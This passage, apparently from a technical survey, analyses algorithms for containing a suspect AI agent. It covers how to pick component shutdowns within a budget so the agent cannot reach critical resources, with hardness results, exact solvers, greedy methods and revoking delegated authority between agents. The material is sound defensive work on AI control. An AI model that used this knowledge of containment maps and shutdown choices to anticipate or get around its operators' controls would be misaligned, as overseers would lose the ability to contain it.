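Methods for the densest *k*-subgraph do not carry over to this problem, because they favour components that have many resources in common. Chlamtáč and colleagues describe a case where 100 components all lead to the same nine resources, and each also leads to one resource of its own. These methods would favour leaving all 100 components running because they overlap heavily, but that exposes 109 resources.

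These factors for exposed resources also assume that every route has only one component between the agent and the resource. Real deployments have longer routes, so the guarantees do not apply to them. The hardness results still apply, because a method for all deployments must also handle the simple ones.

### When nothing critical may stay exposed

As long as each switch stops one component or connection, a minimum cut still shows whether the budget is enough to leave nothing exposed. In the example with four accounts, the minimum cut disables all four, so a budget of 3 is too small.

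The difficulty lies in deciding which resources to give up. If the defender already knew which resources to protect, a minimum cut for those resources would protect them using the least budget.

The critical node problem does not have this easy test. If no two remaining nodes may stay connected, the deleted nodes must include at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a *vertex cover*, and deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of *k* nodes is another problem that Karp proved NP-hard. In the graph with the triangle, A and C form a vertex cover, so deleting them leaves B and D unconnected. Deleting any single node leaves at least one edge.

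Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any approximation factor for the number of connected pairs. If a vertex cover of the allowed size exists, disabling it leaves zero connected pairs. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the method would have to find such a cover.

The same reduction works for the size of the largest remaining group, since removing a vertex cover leaves only groups of one node. Hida and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Finding Critical Nodes in Interdependent Networks with SAT and ILP Solvers*, use it for power and communication networks where a failure in either can cause failures in the other.

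Hermelin, Kaspi and colleagues (2015), in *Parameterized Complexity of Critical Node Cuts*, examined which quantities must be small for the critical node problem to become fixed-parameter tractable. One of these is *treewidth*, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid with ten nodes on each side has treewidth 10. Their main results are:

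| What is small | Fixed-parameter algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Number of deleted nodes | Unlikely: W[1]-hard |
| Number of pairs left connected | No, unless P = NP |
| Deleted nodes and pairs left connected | Yes |
| Number of pairs the deletions disconnect | Yes |
| Treewidth | Unlikely: W[1]-hard |
| Treewidth and pairs left connected | Yes |
| Treewidth and deleted nodes | Open in 2015 |

Their proof for the number of deleted nodes also starts from the clique problem. They replace each edge of *H* with many two-step detours and add an edge between every two nodes of *H* that had none. The middle node of a detour becomes isolated only if both its neighbours are deleted, just as a database in the example is safe only if both its accounts are disabled. Deleting *k* nodes therefore isolates the most middle nodes when those nodes form a clique in *H*.

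The search is manageable when both the number of deletions and the number of pairs allowed to stay connected are small. For any remaining edge, the defender can delete one end, delete the other end, or keep the edge and count its ends as one of the permitted connected pairs. Each option uses up one deletion or one permitted pair, so the main search has at most 3<sup>*k*+*x*</sup> branches for *k* deletions and *x* permitted pairs. With five of each, the limit is 59,049 branches. This helps little when the goal is to split a large network into many small pieces, because those pieces still contain many connected pairs in total.

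### Attacks that appear in many places

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) gives a related hardness result from network security. It models an intrusion as a graph in which each node is a state of the network, including the privileges the intruder has gained so far. Each edge is a single attack step, such as exploiting a flaw in a login program. The defender wants to block every path to the intruder's goal by removing as few attacks as possible.

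Finding the fewest attacks to remove so that every path to the goal is blocked has been proved equivalent to *minimum hitting set*, an NP-hard problem. In that problem, the task is to choose as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Here, the items are attacks, and each set contains the attacks used on one path to the goal. For example, if one path uses attacks 1 and 2, another uses attacks 2 and 3, and a third uses only attack 2, removing attack 2 blocks all three.

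The problem is hard for the same reason as the grouped cut. One attack can appear on many edges, just as many connections can depend on one credential. An input filter that an operator installs on every agent at once would also act on many edges.

Listing every path and then choosing which attacks to block is rarely practical, because there can be too many paths. Jha and colleagues describe a graph whose size grows in proportion to the number of attacks, but whose paths use every possible combination of them. With 20 attacks, there are more than a million combinations.

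The graphs can also be large. In one study, the first test network had two target computers and four kinds of attack. After the researchers added two computers, four more attacks, further vulnerabilities and flexible firewall settings, the attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. A graph with one node per component is much smaller because it does not need a separate node for each combination of privileges. Checking a proposed set of fixes is easy in either kind of graph, since it only requires deleting the affected edges and testing whether the intruder can still reach the goal.

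### Deployments that make the choice easier

The hard cases need many critical resources with overlapping routes. Several common restrictions rule them out.

If there are few critical resources, the defender can consider every set of resources to protect, compute a minimum cut for each, and keep the most valuable set whose cut fits the budget. Ten critical resources require at most 1,024 minimum cuts, however many other components there are, but thirty could require more than a billion. Resources behind exactly the same components count as one, because any shutdown that protects one of them protects them all. In the example from the first section, the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline form one such group, and the payment service forms another.

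A deployment shaped like a tree is also easier, because only one route leads to each resource. If all shutdowns cost the same, polynomial-time algorithms exist. With unequal costs and weights, the problem can still be NP-hard. For example, if each resource has its own route through one component, the defender has to choose the most valuable set of resources whose total cost fits the budget, which is the *knapsack problem*. Knapsack is hard only when the numbers are large or very precise. If costs are small whole numbers, such as 1 to 10, a standard method solves it quickly.

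Efficient algorithms also exist for graphs of small treewidth, which are structurally close to trees. The densest *k*-subgraph problem is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth, and Barnetson and colleagues show that the firebreak problem takes linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth. Small treewidth helps less with the critical node problem. Hermelin and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes about *n*<sup>*w*+1</sup> steps at treewidth *w*, and their own hardness result makes it unlikely that *w* can be removed from the exponent.

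### What this means for a few hundred components

NP-hardness describes how worst-case running time grows with input size. A particular deployment may still be easy to solve, and exact answers may still be feasible at the sizes that matter to an operator.

Operators may also be able to exclude many components before the search begins, because a component matters only if the agent can reach it and it leads to a critical resource. If only 40 of 300 components meet both conditions and have a switch, there are about 848 million ways to disable ten of them. At a million combinations per second, testing them all takes 14 minutes, compared with 44,000 years for the full 300. That may be too slow during an incident, but operators could run the search in advance. A method that discards poor combinations early could be much faster.

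Most computer scientists believe that no software can quickly find the best shutdowns for every possible deployment, so an operator has reason to doubt any vendor who promises this. A quick answer may be the best one, but the operator cannot assume so without a proof or an independent bound. Success on a small deployment is also weak evidence about a larger one. Hida and Tsuchiya solved their problem exactly on networks of up to 30 nodes, and possibly larger ones. Their model of failures spreading between two networks is more complicated than reachability, so containment may be exactly solvable on much larger networks, but this would need testing.

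The theorems apply to AI deployments because they hold for any directed graph, but none of these works measured how often the maps of real agent systems contain the difficult patterns. Operators can influence whether these patterns occur when they design a system. If hundreds of databases each accept a different pair of accounts, the deployment has exactly the structure used in the clique proof. The best choice is easy to find when each database accepts only one account and disabling any account uses the same amount of the budget, because the operator can disable the accounts that open the greatest total weight of databases.

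## Methods that find the best choice exactly

The budgeted reach problem is NP-hard, but several methods always find the best shutdowns, and each is fast on a certain kind of map.

### Trying every set of resources to protect

When there are only a few critical resources, the defender can compute a minimum cut for each subset of them and choose the most valuable subset whose cut fits the budget.

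In the example with the code runner, the message queue and the ticketing tool, the customer database, the file backup and the deployment pipeline count as one group, which leaves four sets to consider:

| Resources to protect | Components in the minimum cut | Cost | Weight protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Payment service | Ticketing tool | 1 | 1 |
| Customer database, file backup and deployment pipeline | Code runner and message queue | 2 | 3 |
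| All four | Code runner, message queue and ticketing tool | 3 | 4 |

With a budget of 2, the defender protects the database, the backup and the pipeline. The table also gives the best choice for every other budget, so the defender can prepare it before knowing how many shutdowns they will be able to make.

The method always finds the best choice. The best shutdowns protect some set of resources, and the minimum cut for that set uses no more of the budget than those shutdowns do. When the defender checks that set, they therefore find a cut that fits the budget and protects at least as much.

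Each additional resource or group doubles the work. At the speed Zhan and colleagues measured on their small test workflows, the 1,024 sets for ten resources would take 0.03 seconds, the sets for 20 resources about half a minute, and the sets for 30 about nine hours. Each computation takes longer on larger maps.

If protecting one set costs more than the budget, the defender can skip every set that contains it, because protecting those costs at least as much. The defender can also stop a flow computation as soon as the flow exceeds the budget. If every shutdown costs 1, each new path adds at least one unit of flow, so with a budget of 10 the computation needs at most 11 paths.

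### The problem as an integer program

A deployment with hundreds of separate critical resources needs another method. The defender can write the whole problem as an integer program and give it to general-purpose software. The unknown *y*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 if the defender disables component *v* and 0 otherwise. The unknown *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 if the agent can still reach *v*:

$$\min \sum_{t \in T} w(t)\,x_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s = 1, \;\; \sum_v c(v)\,y_v \le B, \;\; x_v \ge x_u - y_v \;\text{ for every edge } (u,v)$$

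The last condition passes reachability along each arrow from *u* to *v*. If the agent can reach *u* and component *v* is on, the right-hand side is 1, so *x*<sub>*v*</sub> must be 1. If *v* is off or the agent cannot reach *u*, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the condition for this arrow allows *x*<sub>*v*</sub> to be 0. The defender fixes *y*<sub>*v*</sub> at 0 for the source, the critical resources and any component without a dependable switch.

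The program has two unknowns per component and one condition per connection, so 300 components and 2,000 connections give 600 unknowns and about 2,000 conditions. Only the *y* values have to be restricted to whole numbers. Once they are, the lowest *x* values that satisfy the conditions are all 0 or 1, so the software only has to search over the switch settings.

The program also handles two complications that make cuts harder to compute. For a joint node *j* that needs both *u* and *v*, the defender writes

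$$x_j \ge x_u + x_v - 1$$

which forces *x*<sub>*j*</sub> to 1 only if the agent can reach both. If several switches can stop the same component, the sum of their unknowns takes the place of *y*<sub>*v*</sub>, much as in the integer program that Zhan and colleagues use for shared switches.

### Branch and bound

As with shared switches, the software first lets the *y* values be fractions. This easier problem, called the *relaxation*, gives a lower bound on the weight that must stay exposed, because allowing more choices cannot raise the minimum.

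In the example with a budget of 1, the relaxation disables half of the code runner and half of the message queue. The database, the backup and the pipeline are then each half reachable and the payment service is fully reachable, for a total of 2.5. The true minimum for a real shutdown is 3, because disabling the ticketing tool leaves three resources exposed and disabling either of the other components leaves all four.

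To close the gap, the software picks a component with a fractional value and considers both possibilities. Suppose it picks the code runner:

- If the code runner is off, the budget is gone. The agent still reaches all four resources through the message queue and the ticketing tool, so the exposed weight is 4.
- If the code runner is on, the agent reaches the database, the backup and the pipeline whatever else the defender does. The relaxation now spends the whole budget on the ticketing tool, which leaves an exposed weight of 3.

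Both answers consist of whole shutdowns, so the search is over, and the best choice is to disable the ticketing tool. On a larger map, the software keeps splitting the problem this way and drops a branch as soon as that branch's lower bound is no better than the best complete choice found so far. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

How long the search takes depends heavily on how close the bounds are to the value of the best real choice. With a budget of 2, the relaxation of the example disables the whole code runner and the whole message queue, so no branching is necessary. But suppose the agent can use 100 accounts, each pair of accounts has its own database that either account can open, and the defender can disable 50 accounts. The relaxation disables half of each account and gives a bound of 2,475 exposed databases out of 4,950, but any real choice of 50 accounts leaves 3,725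 exposed. Deciding about one account barely raises the bound because 99 identical accounts remain, so the number of branches can become very large.

Branch and bound is still useful if the defender has to stop it early. Suppose that after a minute the best choice found leaves a weight of 14 exposed and the lowest bound among the remaining branches is 12. The defender then knows that no choice can leave less than 12.

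### Adding routes only when they are needed

Another way to write the program has a condition for every route instead of every edge. For each route *P* from the source to a critical resource *t*,

$$x_t + \sum_{v \in P} y_v \ge 1$$

Either the resource counts as exposed, or the defender disables at least one component on the route.

There can be far more routes than components. If the way to a database has 20 stages, with two interchangeable components at each stage, there are 40 components but more than a million routes. The software therefore starts without these conditions and adds one only when a proposed answer violates it. To check for violations, it gives each component a length of *y*<sub>*v*</sub> and finds the shortest route to each resource. If the route's total length plus *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is less than 1, the proposed answer violates that route's condition, so the software adds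 it.

In the example with a budget of 2, this takes three rounds:

1. Without any conditions, the best answer disables nothing and counts all four resources as safe. The check finds a route to each of them, through the code runner for three of them and through the ticketing tool for the payment service. The software adds these four routes.
2. The new answer disables the code runner and the ticketing tool. The check finds that the agent still reaches the database, the backup and the pipeline through the message queue, so the software adds three more routes.
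3. The new answer disables the code runner and the message queue and counts the payment service as exposed. The check finds no route to the other three resources.

This answer is optimal because it satisfies every condition of the full problem, and dropping conditions cannot raise the minimum.

These seven routes are all the routes in the example, but on a large map the software often needs only a small share of the routes. The lower bounds are the same as with edge conditions, so the benefit is a smaller program. A defender with a few hundred components can use the edge version. The route version is more useful when the full program would not fit in memory.

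### Trees and tree-like maps

On a tree, where only one route leads to each component, disabling a component protects everything behind it. If all shutdowns use the same amount of the budget, the defender needs to consider only the first component on each branch that can be disabled, and disables the ones with the most critical weight behind them.

Unequal costs require more care. Suppose the agent can reach these components:

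```
agent
├── job scheduler (cost 2)
│   ├── report tool (cost 1) → sales database (weight 4)
│   ├── export tool (cost 1) → contract archive (weight 3)
│   └── sync tool (cost 1) → staff directory (weight 2)
└── mail tool (cost 2) → customer list (weight 6)
```

The defender works out the smallest weight that would stay exposed on each branch for every amount they could spend there:

| Spent on the branch | Exposed behind the job scheduler | Exposed behind the mail tool |
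|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to split the budget between the branches. With a budget of 2, the best split spends everything on the first branch, which disables the job scheduler and leaves 6 exposed. With a budget of 3, the best split spends 1 on the first branch and 2 on the second, which disables the report tool and the mail tool and leaves 5 exposed. These two choices have no components in common, so a defender who disables the job scheduler first and then spends the last unit will miss the best choice for a budget of 3.

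On a deeper tree, the defender starts with the components furthest from the agent and works back toward it, making one such table for each component. This method, called *dynamic programming*, solves each small part of a problem once and combines the results. If costs are whole numbers, the number of steps is roughly the number of components times the square of the budget. For 300 components and a budget of 10, that is about 30,000 steps.

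Most deployments are not trees, but some are close to one. For these, the defender can sort the components into overlapping groups that themselves form a tree. Any two directly connected components must share at least one group, and the groups containing each component must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible.

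The defender works through the groups as they would the components of a tree. For each group, they keep a table with one entry for every combination of states its members could be in. They can forget the components they have already processed, because those connect to the rest of the map only through the current group's members. The tables therefore stay small if the groups are small, however many groups there are.

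### Corporate networks as a test

Researchers have tested these methods most extensively on Active Directory networks, where the attacker starts from one of several ordinary accounts and tries to reach Domain Admin, the most powerful administrator account.

This problem has many starting accounts and one target, Domain Admin, while containment has one source, the agent, and many critical resources. If every arrow is reversed, Domain Admin corresponds to the agent and the starting accounts correspond to the critical resources. Cutting off as many starting accounts as possible is then the budgeted reach problem with equal weights.

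Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, solves this problem with the edge-based integer program, apart from the reversed arrows. The defender places up to ten *honeypots*, which are decoys that stop an intruder who enters them. An attacker who can recognise honeypots goes around them, so on the map a honeypot has the same effect as a shutdown. Ngo drew 50 starting accounts at random in each of ten trials, allowed honeypots only on computers, and recorded these averages:

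| Nodes | Connections | Running time | Starting accounts that could still reach Domain Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,624 | 6,955 | 0.12 seconds | 67.0% |
| 3,123 | 15,767 | 0.20 seconds | 60.6% |
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 0.09 seconds | 35.4% |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 0.28 seconds | 53.0% |
| 13,834 | 94,878 | 1.29 seconds | 98.4% |

These times are short enough for use during an incident, but an optimal choice can still be a poor defence. The network with 13,834 nodes imitates a real university's network at a tenth of its size. The best ten honeypots there cut off fewer than 2% of the starting accounts. On the full-size imitation, with about 137,000 nodes, ten honeypots could not cut off any starting accounts. In such cases, an exact method lets the defender establish that the budget is too small, which a method without a guarantee could not do.

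Ngo attributes the speed to the tree-like structure of these networks. Mingyu Guo and colleagues examined that structure in two earlier papers, but with different objectives. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, the attacker takes the shortest route, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the defender minimises the attacker's average chance of success over all starting accounts.

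One exact method picks a starting account and finds its shortest route to Domain Admin. The defender must either close a connection on that route or leave the route open. The method tries every option and repeats the process, which covers all the choices that could be best. This took 5.5 seconds on a network with 5,997 nodes, five starting accounts and a budget of 10. Only 339 of the nodes could reach Domain Admin, so the rest of the network did not matter.

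Their dynamic program was far faster but works only on networks without cycles. In a small worked example, three starting nodes all lead to a fourth node, which leads to two more, and each of those leads to Domain Admin. The defender can close two connections, but not those leading directly to Domain Admin. The program works outwards from Domain Admin and records each node's distance from it. By the time it reaches the fourth node, it has recorded that both nodes ahead are one step from Domain Admin. Closing both connections out of the fourth node cuts off all three starting nodes.

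If *l* is the length of the longest attack route, *w* the treewidth of the grouping, *b* the budget and *n* the number of nodes, the running time grows at worst in proportion to

$$(l+2)^{w+1}\, b^2\, n$$

The factor is *l* + 2 because each member of a group can be at any distance from 0 to *l*, or have no route left. For containment, only two states matter, reachable or not, so the factor would fall to 2. With a treewidth of 5, a budget of 10 and 300 components, the formula then gives about two million steps.

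After Guo and colleagues removed four nodes to eliminate the cycles, the dynamic program took 0.007 seconds with the same budget and number of starting accounts. But with a budget of 20 and ten starting accounts, they could not solve the original network exactly, because the first method was too slow and the dynamic program could not handle the cycles.

This limit comes from their objective. If the defender only wanted to cut off as many starting accounts as possible, ten accounts would require at most 1,024 minimum cuts, whatever the budget. Minimum cuts do not help a defender who wants to lengthen the remaining routes, but a defender who can accept the simpler objective may be able to solve a much larger problem.

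### Shortening the map

In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo and colleagues allow cycles and assume a stronger attacker, who picks the starting account and route with the best chance of success. The defender again closes a limited number of connections, this time to minimize that chance. The paper compares two exact methods.

The first is a dynamic program that records the distance between every two members of a group, because in a graph with cycles, a route can leave the group and come back. In the worst case, the number of combinations of these distances grows exponentially with the square of the treewidth, so even slightly larger groups can make the program too slow.

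The other method relies on most nodes in these networks having only one useful outgoing connection. An attacker who enters a chain of such nodes can only follow it to the end. The defender therefore never needs to close more than one connection in a chain. The best one to close is the last that can be closed, because this also stops attackers who join the chain partway along. The method replaces each chain with a single connection and solves an integer program on the resulting, much smaller network.

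On a desktop computer, with 20 starting accounts, the average running times were as follows:

| Nodes | Budget | Dynamic program | Integer program on the shortened network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 5 | 0.10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 5,997 | 10 | 0.18 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 12,001 | 5 | 4.3 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 12,001 | 10 | No result | 0.03 seconds |
| 3,015 | 5 | No result | 0.09 seconds |
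| 3,015 | 10 | No result | 0.10 seconds |

Where both methods finished, they found equally good defences, as expected. The network with 3,015 nodes was the smallest but also the hardest, because it was the least like a tree. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to how long an exact method will take.

### Where exact solvers run out

Exact solvers can also fail on tiny networks. Hida and Tsuchiya minimised the size of the largest remaining group in their linked power and communication networks. They first used a *SAT solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to find the maximum number of stages in which failures could spread. They then wrote an integer program that covered only those stages.

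With 20 nodes and four initial failures, the running time on a laptop ranged from 10 seconds to two hours. With 30 nodes and six initial failures, it ranged from 12 minutes to almost nine hours. The integer program took over 90% of the time in the slowest cases. The exact solutions were much better than those from two quick methods that took less than a second. On the 30-node networks, the largest remaining group averaged 3.2 nodes in the exact solutions, compared with 7.5 and 8.0 for the quick methods.

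These networks were hundreds of times smaller than Ngo's, but their integer programs were not hundreds of times smaller. Hida and Tsuchiya had to track whether every pair of nodes was connected at every stage, which takes more than 100,000 unknowns for 30 nodes and 12 stages. The budgeted reach problem needs only 60 unknowns for 30 components, because it tracks only what the agent can reach. The classical critical node problem has no stages, but it also counts pairs, and 100 nodes form 4,950 pairs. Slow results on either problem are therefore weak evidence that the containment problem would be slow to solve on a map of the same size.

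A containment problem can become just as large if the map changes over time. In another set of tests, Ngo used an integer program as one step of a larger search on networks whose connections open and close. It ran out of memory on five of 12 networks, all with fewer than 7,000 nodes. Such a program needs a separate unknown for each node in each snapshot, so 3,000 nodes over the 1,000 snapshots Ngo used require about three million unknowns.

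### What an agent deployment would need

None of these tests used a map of an AI deployment. An AI deployment is most likely to have similar running times if its map resembles an Active Directory network once the defender has removed from the map every component that the agent cannot reach or that leads to no critical resource.

The corporate networks are easy because most nodes have only one useful connection leading out towards Domain Admin. In a containment map the arrows are reversed, so the equivalent condition is that most components have only one connection leading in from the agent's side. A credential that opens 100 databases does not slow the method if nothing else opens them. A message queue that 20 agents can write to, or a database that accepts several credentials, makes the map less like a tree. Agent deployments often share queues and memory stores, so operators should not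 assume that their maps are close to trees.

The tests also left out two features of agent deployments. Every honeypot or closed connection used one unit of the budget and acted in one place, whereas revoking a shared credential can close many connections. No action needed two prerequisites at once. An integer program can represent both features, but these running times do not show how much longer it would take to solve with them included.

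The networks were mostly synthetic, because companies treat their real ones as sensitive. Guo and colleagues attribute the tree-like structure to the recommended practice of organising Active Directory by company department. Few agent deployments follow such a plan, and a program that follows it may generate networks that are more regular than real ones.

A deployment with a few hundred components is much smaller than any of the networks in these Active Directory tests, which should make the problem easier to solve, although the deployment's structure could make it harder. The operator can find out before an incident by running the integer program on their own map for each budget they might have, recording how long it takes and storing the answers. The answers need recomputing when the map changes. If the software does not finish within the time available in an emergency, the gap between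 its best choice and its lower bound is the most a longer search could improve the result.

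## Fast methods without a guarantee of the best choice

If an exact method does not finish in time, the defender needs a faster one, even though it may miss the best choice. The simplest is *greedy selection*, in which the defender disables the component whose shutdown protects the most critical weight, updates the map, and repeats until the budget runs out. If some shutdowns use more of the budget than others, the defender compares the weight they protect per unit of budget. Zhan and colleagues also tried a greedy variant of their containment system.

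The defender scores a component by removing it from the map and checking what the agent can still reach. Choosing ten shutdowns of equal cost on a map with 300 components and 2,000 connections takes at most 3,000 searches, or about six million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

### Scoring every shutdown at once

A single calculation can replace the 300 searches at each step. A component *dominates* a resource if every route from the source to that resource passes through the component. Disabling one component protects exactly the resources it dominates.

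These relations form a *dominator tree*, in which each component hangs below its nearest dominator. For the example with the code runner, the message queue and the ticketing tool, the tree is:

```
agent
├── code runner
├── message queue
├── ticketing tool
│   └── payment service
├── customer database
├── file backup
└── deployment pipeline
```

Disabling a component protects the total weight below it in the tree. The payment service is below the ticketing tool, so disabling the tool protects a weight of 1. The database, the backup and the pipeline are directly below the agent because the agent can reach them through either the runner or the queue, so neither component is on every route. In 1979, Thomas Lengauer and Robert Tarjan published an algorithm that builds such a tree in time almost proportional to the number of connections.

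On a map of a few hundred components, the separate searches are fast enough. The tree saves more time when connections work only with some probability. Xie and colleagues, who study false rumours, draw many random versions of a social network, build a dominator tree for each, and average the number of accounts below each candidate. According to *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (2024), the earlier greedy method estimated the effect of blocking each candidate by repeatedly simulating the rumour's spread. With 1,000 random versions of a 300-component map, ten greedy steps need 10,000 trees instead of three million searches.

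The tree is valid only if one open route is enough to reach a component. That isn't true of a map with joint nodes, so the defender has to go back to testing components one by one.

### Why greedy selection can fail

With a budget of 2 in the example, greedy selection disables the ticketing tool first, because disabling either the runner or the queue alone protects nothing. Disabling either one second then protects nothing more. The agent can still reach three critical resources, whereas disabling both the runner and the queue would have left only one.

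If the runner and the queue led to *m* resources instead of three, the best pair would protect all *m*, but greedy selection would still protect only one. Greedy selection therefore cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible protection.

Greedy methods do have such a guarantee for many other problems. In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the maximum if all choices cost the same, adding one never does harm, and returns diminish. If *f*(*X*) is the weight that a set of shutdowns *X* protects, returns diminish when

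$$f(X \cup \{a\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{a\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y$$

This property means that a shutdown adds less protection when the defender has already made others. It holds for components in series. If the only route to a database runs through a code runner and then a queue, disabling either one protects the database, and disabling the other as well adds nothing. The property fails for components in parallel, which must all be disabled to protect a resource. In the earlier example, disabling the queue alone adds nothing, but disabling it once the runner is off protects three resources. Xie and colleagues prove that their rumour problem also lacks the property, and they warn that greedy methods for it may have no approximation guarantee.

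On a tree, only overlap in series can occur, which is why picking the heaviest branches works there when all shutdowns cost the same.

Scoring pairs of components as well as single ones would let the defender find the best pair in the example. With 300 components there are 44,850 pairs, which is still manageable. But this method fails when three components lead to the same resources, because disabling any two of them protects nothing. Scoring triples takes far more work and fails in the same way when four components lead to the same resources.

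Xie and colleagues propose a different fix, GreedyReplace, which gives priority to accounts that receive the rumour directly from its starting points. Blocking all of these accounts is the best choice when the budget is unlimited, but greedy selection may miss this solution by picking accounts further away.

Suppose an agent reaches two helper agents. Both lead to a gateway with ten databases behind it, and each helper also has one database of its own. With a budget of 2, greedy selection disables the gateway and then one helper, which protects 11 databases. Disabling both helpers protects all 12. With a budget of 1, however, strictly preferring the agent's direct neighbours would protect only one database, while disabling the gateway would protect ten. In the example with the runner and the queue, all three candidates are direct neighbours of the agent, so this preference doesn't help choose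 between them.

### Withdrawing one agent's authority over another

The difference between series and parallel also matters after the defender has chosen what to switch off, when working out which agents the shutdown affects. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) studies this for agents that delegate tasks to one another. Its graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises, and starts at *roots*, the parties that everyone accepts as a source of authority. An agent may act as long as at least one chain of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

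If an operator withdraws a set *R* of delegations, the agents that should lose their authority are

$$\mathrm{Lost}(R) \;=\; \mathrm{Reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{Reach}(G - R)$$

Reach is the set of agents with a chain from a root, and the backslash removes the second set from the first. For a single delegation, the result is the set of agents whose chains all include it, so a dominator calculation finds them. Liu and colleagues compute the set with two graph searches, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

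Simpler rules can stop too many agents or too few. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise a shared specialist, which authorises a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, a rule that stops everything downstream will stop the specialist and the helper and lose their work, although the billing agent still authorises them. Now suppose that only the scheduling agent authorises the specialist, and the helper belongs to another company. After the same withdrawal, a rule that acts only within the first company's systems will stop the specialist but leave the helper running without valid authority.

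Withdrawals also interact. If the scheduling agent and the billing agent both withdraw, the specialist loses all authority. But if a system computes the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph, both results are empty, so combining them misses the specialist. This case, which has the same structure as the code runner and the message queue, is enough to prove that joint effects can exceed the union of single effects. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs of 80 agents. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. A system can avoid this error by removing all the withdrawn delegations before it searches, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

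The researchers also ran test workflows in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent systems, and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals on the recorded delegations. The rule that stops everything downstream was correct for 35.7% of them, and the rule confined to one organisation for 49.0%. In all 320 cases selected because a shared agent still had another delegator, the downstream rule stopped that agent anyway. These percentages depend on the workflows the researchers chose. They ran 25 distinct combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each.

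Applications written by other people are better evidence of how often agents have several delegators. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications on GitHub, and 31 of the graphs had at least one node with several incoming arrows. Parallel routes, which can mislead greedy selection, may therefore be common in agent deployments. But these graphs averaged only about eight nodes, and exact methods would solve problems of that size immediately.

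An agent's authority is separate from its exposure to the suspect agent. Suppose the scheduling agent is the suspect. The specialist keeps its authority through the billing agent, but if it has already acted on the suspect's instructions, it counts as part of the source. To find what the suspect can still reach, the defender applies the same formula with the suspect and everything it has influenced in place of the roots. The formula assumes that any one delegation is enough, so it doesn't cover actions that need several approvals.

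### Charging a price for each exposed resource

Minimum cuts offer another fast method, and this one handles parallel components correctly. Instead of fixing a budget, the defender sets a price λ for each unit of critical weight left exposed, and minimises the combined bill:

$$\min_{X} \; \sum_{a \in X} c(a) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t \,\in\, T \,\cap\, \mathrm{Reach}(S,\; G - X)} w(t)$$

One minimum cut solves this, as long as each switch stops one component or connection. In the pipe network, the edge from each critical resource to the artificial end point now has a capacity of λ × *w*(*t*) instead of infinite capacity. Cutting that edge means leaving the resource exposed and adding λ × *w*(*t*) to the total being minimized.

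The bills in the example at three different prices are:

| Disabled | Cost | Resources exposed | Bill at λ = 0.5 | Bill at λ = 0.75 | Bill at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | **2** | 3 | 6 |
| Ticketing tool | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Code runner and message queue | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | **2.75** | 3.5 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The defender disables nothing when the price on exposure is low and disables everything when it is high. At prices in between, the priced cut finds the runner and the queue, the pair that greedy selection missed. Any choice the method finds has the least exposure possible for its cost, because a choice that cost no more and exposed less would have had a lower total of cost and priced exposure.

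However, the method can miss the best choice for a given budget. Disabling the ticketing tool is the best use of a budget of 1, but no value of λ leads the method to it. The total for this choice is 1 + 3λ, which is lower than the total for doing nothing only if λ is above 1, and lower than the total for disabling the runner and the queue only if λ is below 0.5.

The defender can compute which prices to try. Starting from two known choices, they find the price at which the two bills are equal and solve the problem at that price. Doing nothing and disabling all three have equal bills at λ = 0.75, where the minimum cut disables the runner and the queue. Repeating the step with this new choice and each of the first two, at λ = 2/3 and λ = 1, finds no lower bill, so the list is complete after three minimum cuts.

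The list is always short because raising the price only ever moves resources from exposed to protected, so the choice changes at most once per critical resource. *Improved Balanced Flow Computation Using Parametric Flow* (2015) gives a similar limit for a related network, whose minimum cut changes at most *n* − 2 times as the price varies, where *n* is the number of nodes. Such limits depend on how the price enters the network. *Complexity of Source-Sink Monotone 2-Parameter Min Cut* (2021) traces the general form of the limit to Gallo, Grigoriadis and Tarjan, and notes that networks outside their class can have exponentially many different minimum cuts even when only one price varies.

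A defender whose budget falls between two entries on the list can take the lower entry and use greedy selection for the remaining budget. With a budget of 1 in the example, the lower entry is to do nothing, and greedy selection then disables the ticketing tool. The combined method finds the best choice for every budget in this example but may not on other maps.

### A guarantee if the budget can stretch

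The priced cut comes with a guarantee for defenders who are able to exceed their budget. Babay, Dinitz and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Epidemic Spread using Probabilistic Diffusion Models on Networks*, restate it from work published in 2005. For any number θ between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time method finds a cut that costs at most *B*/θ and leaves at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

times as many nodes reachable as the best cut of cost *B*. With θ = 1/2, the defender spends at most twice the budget and leaves at most twice the minimum exposed.

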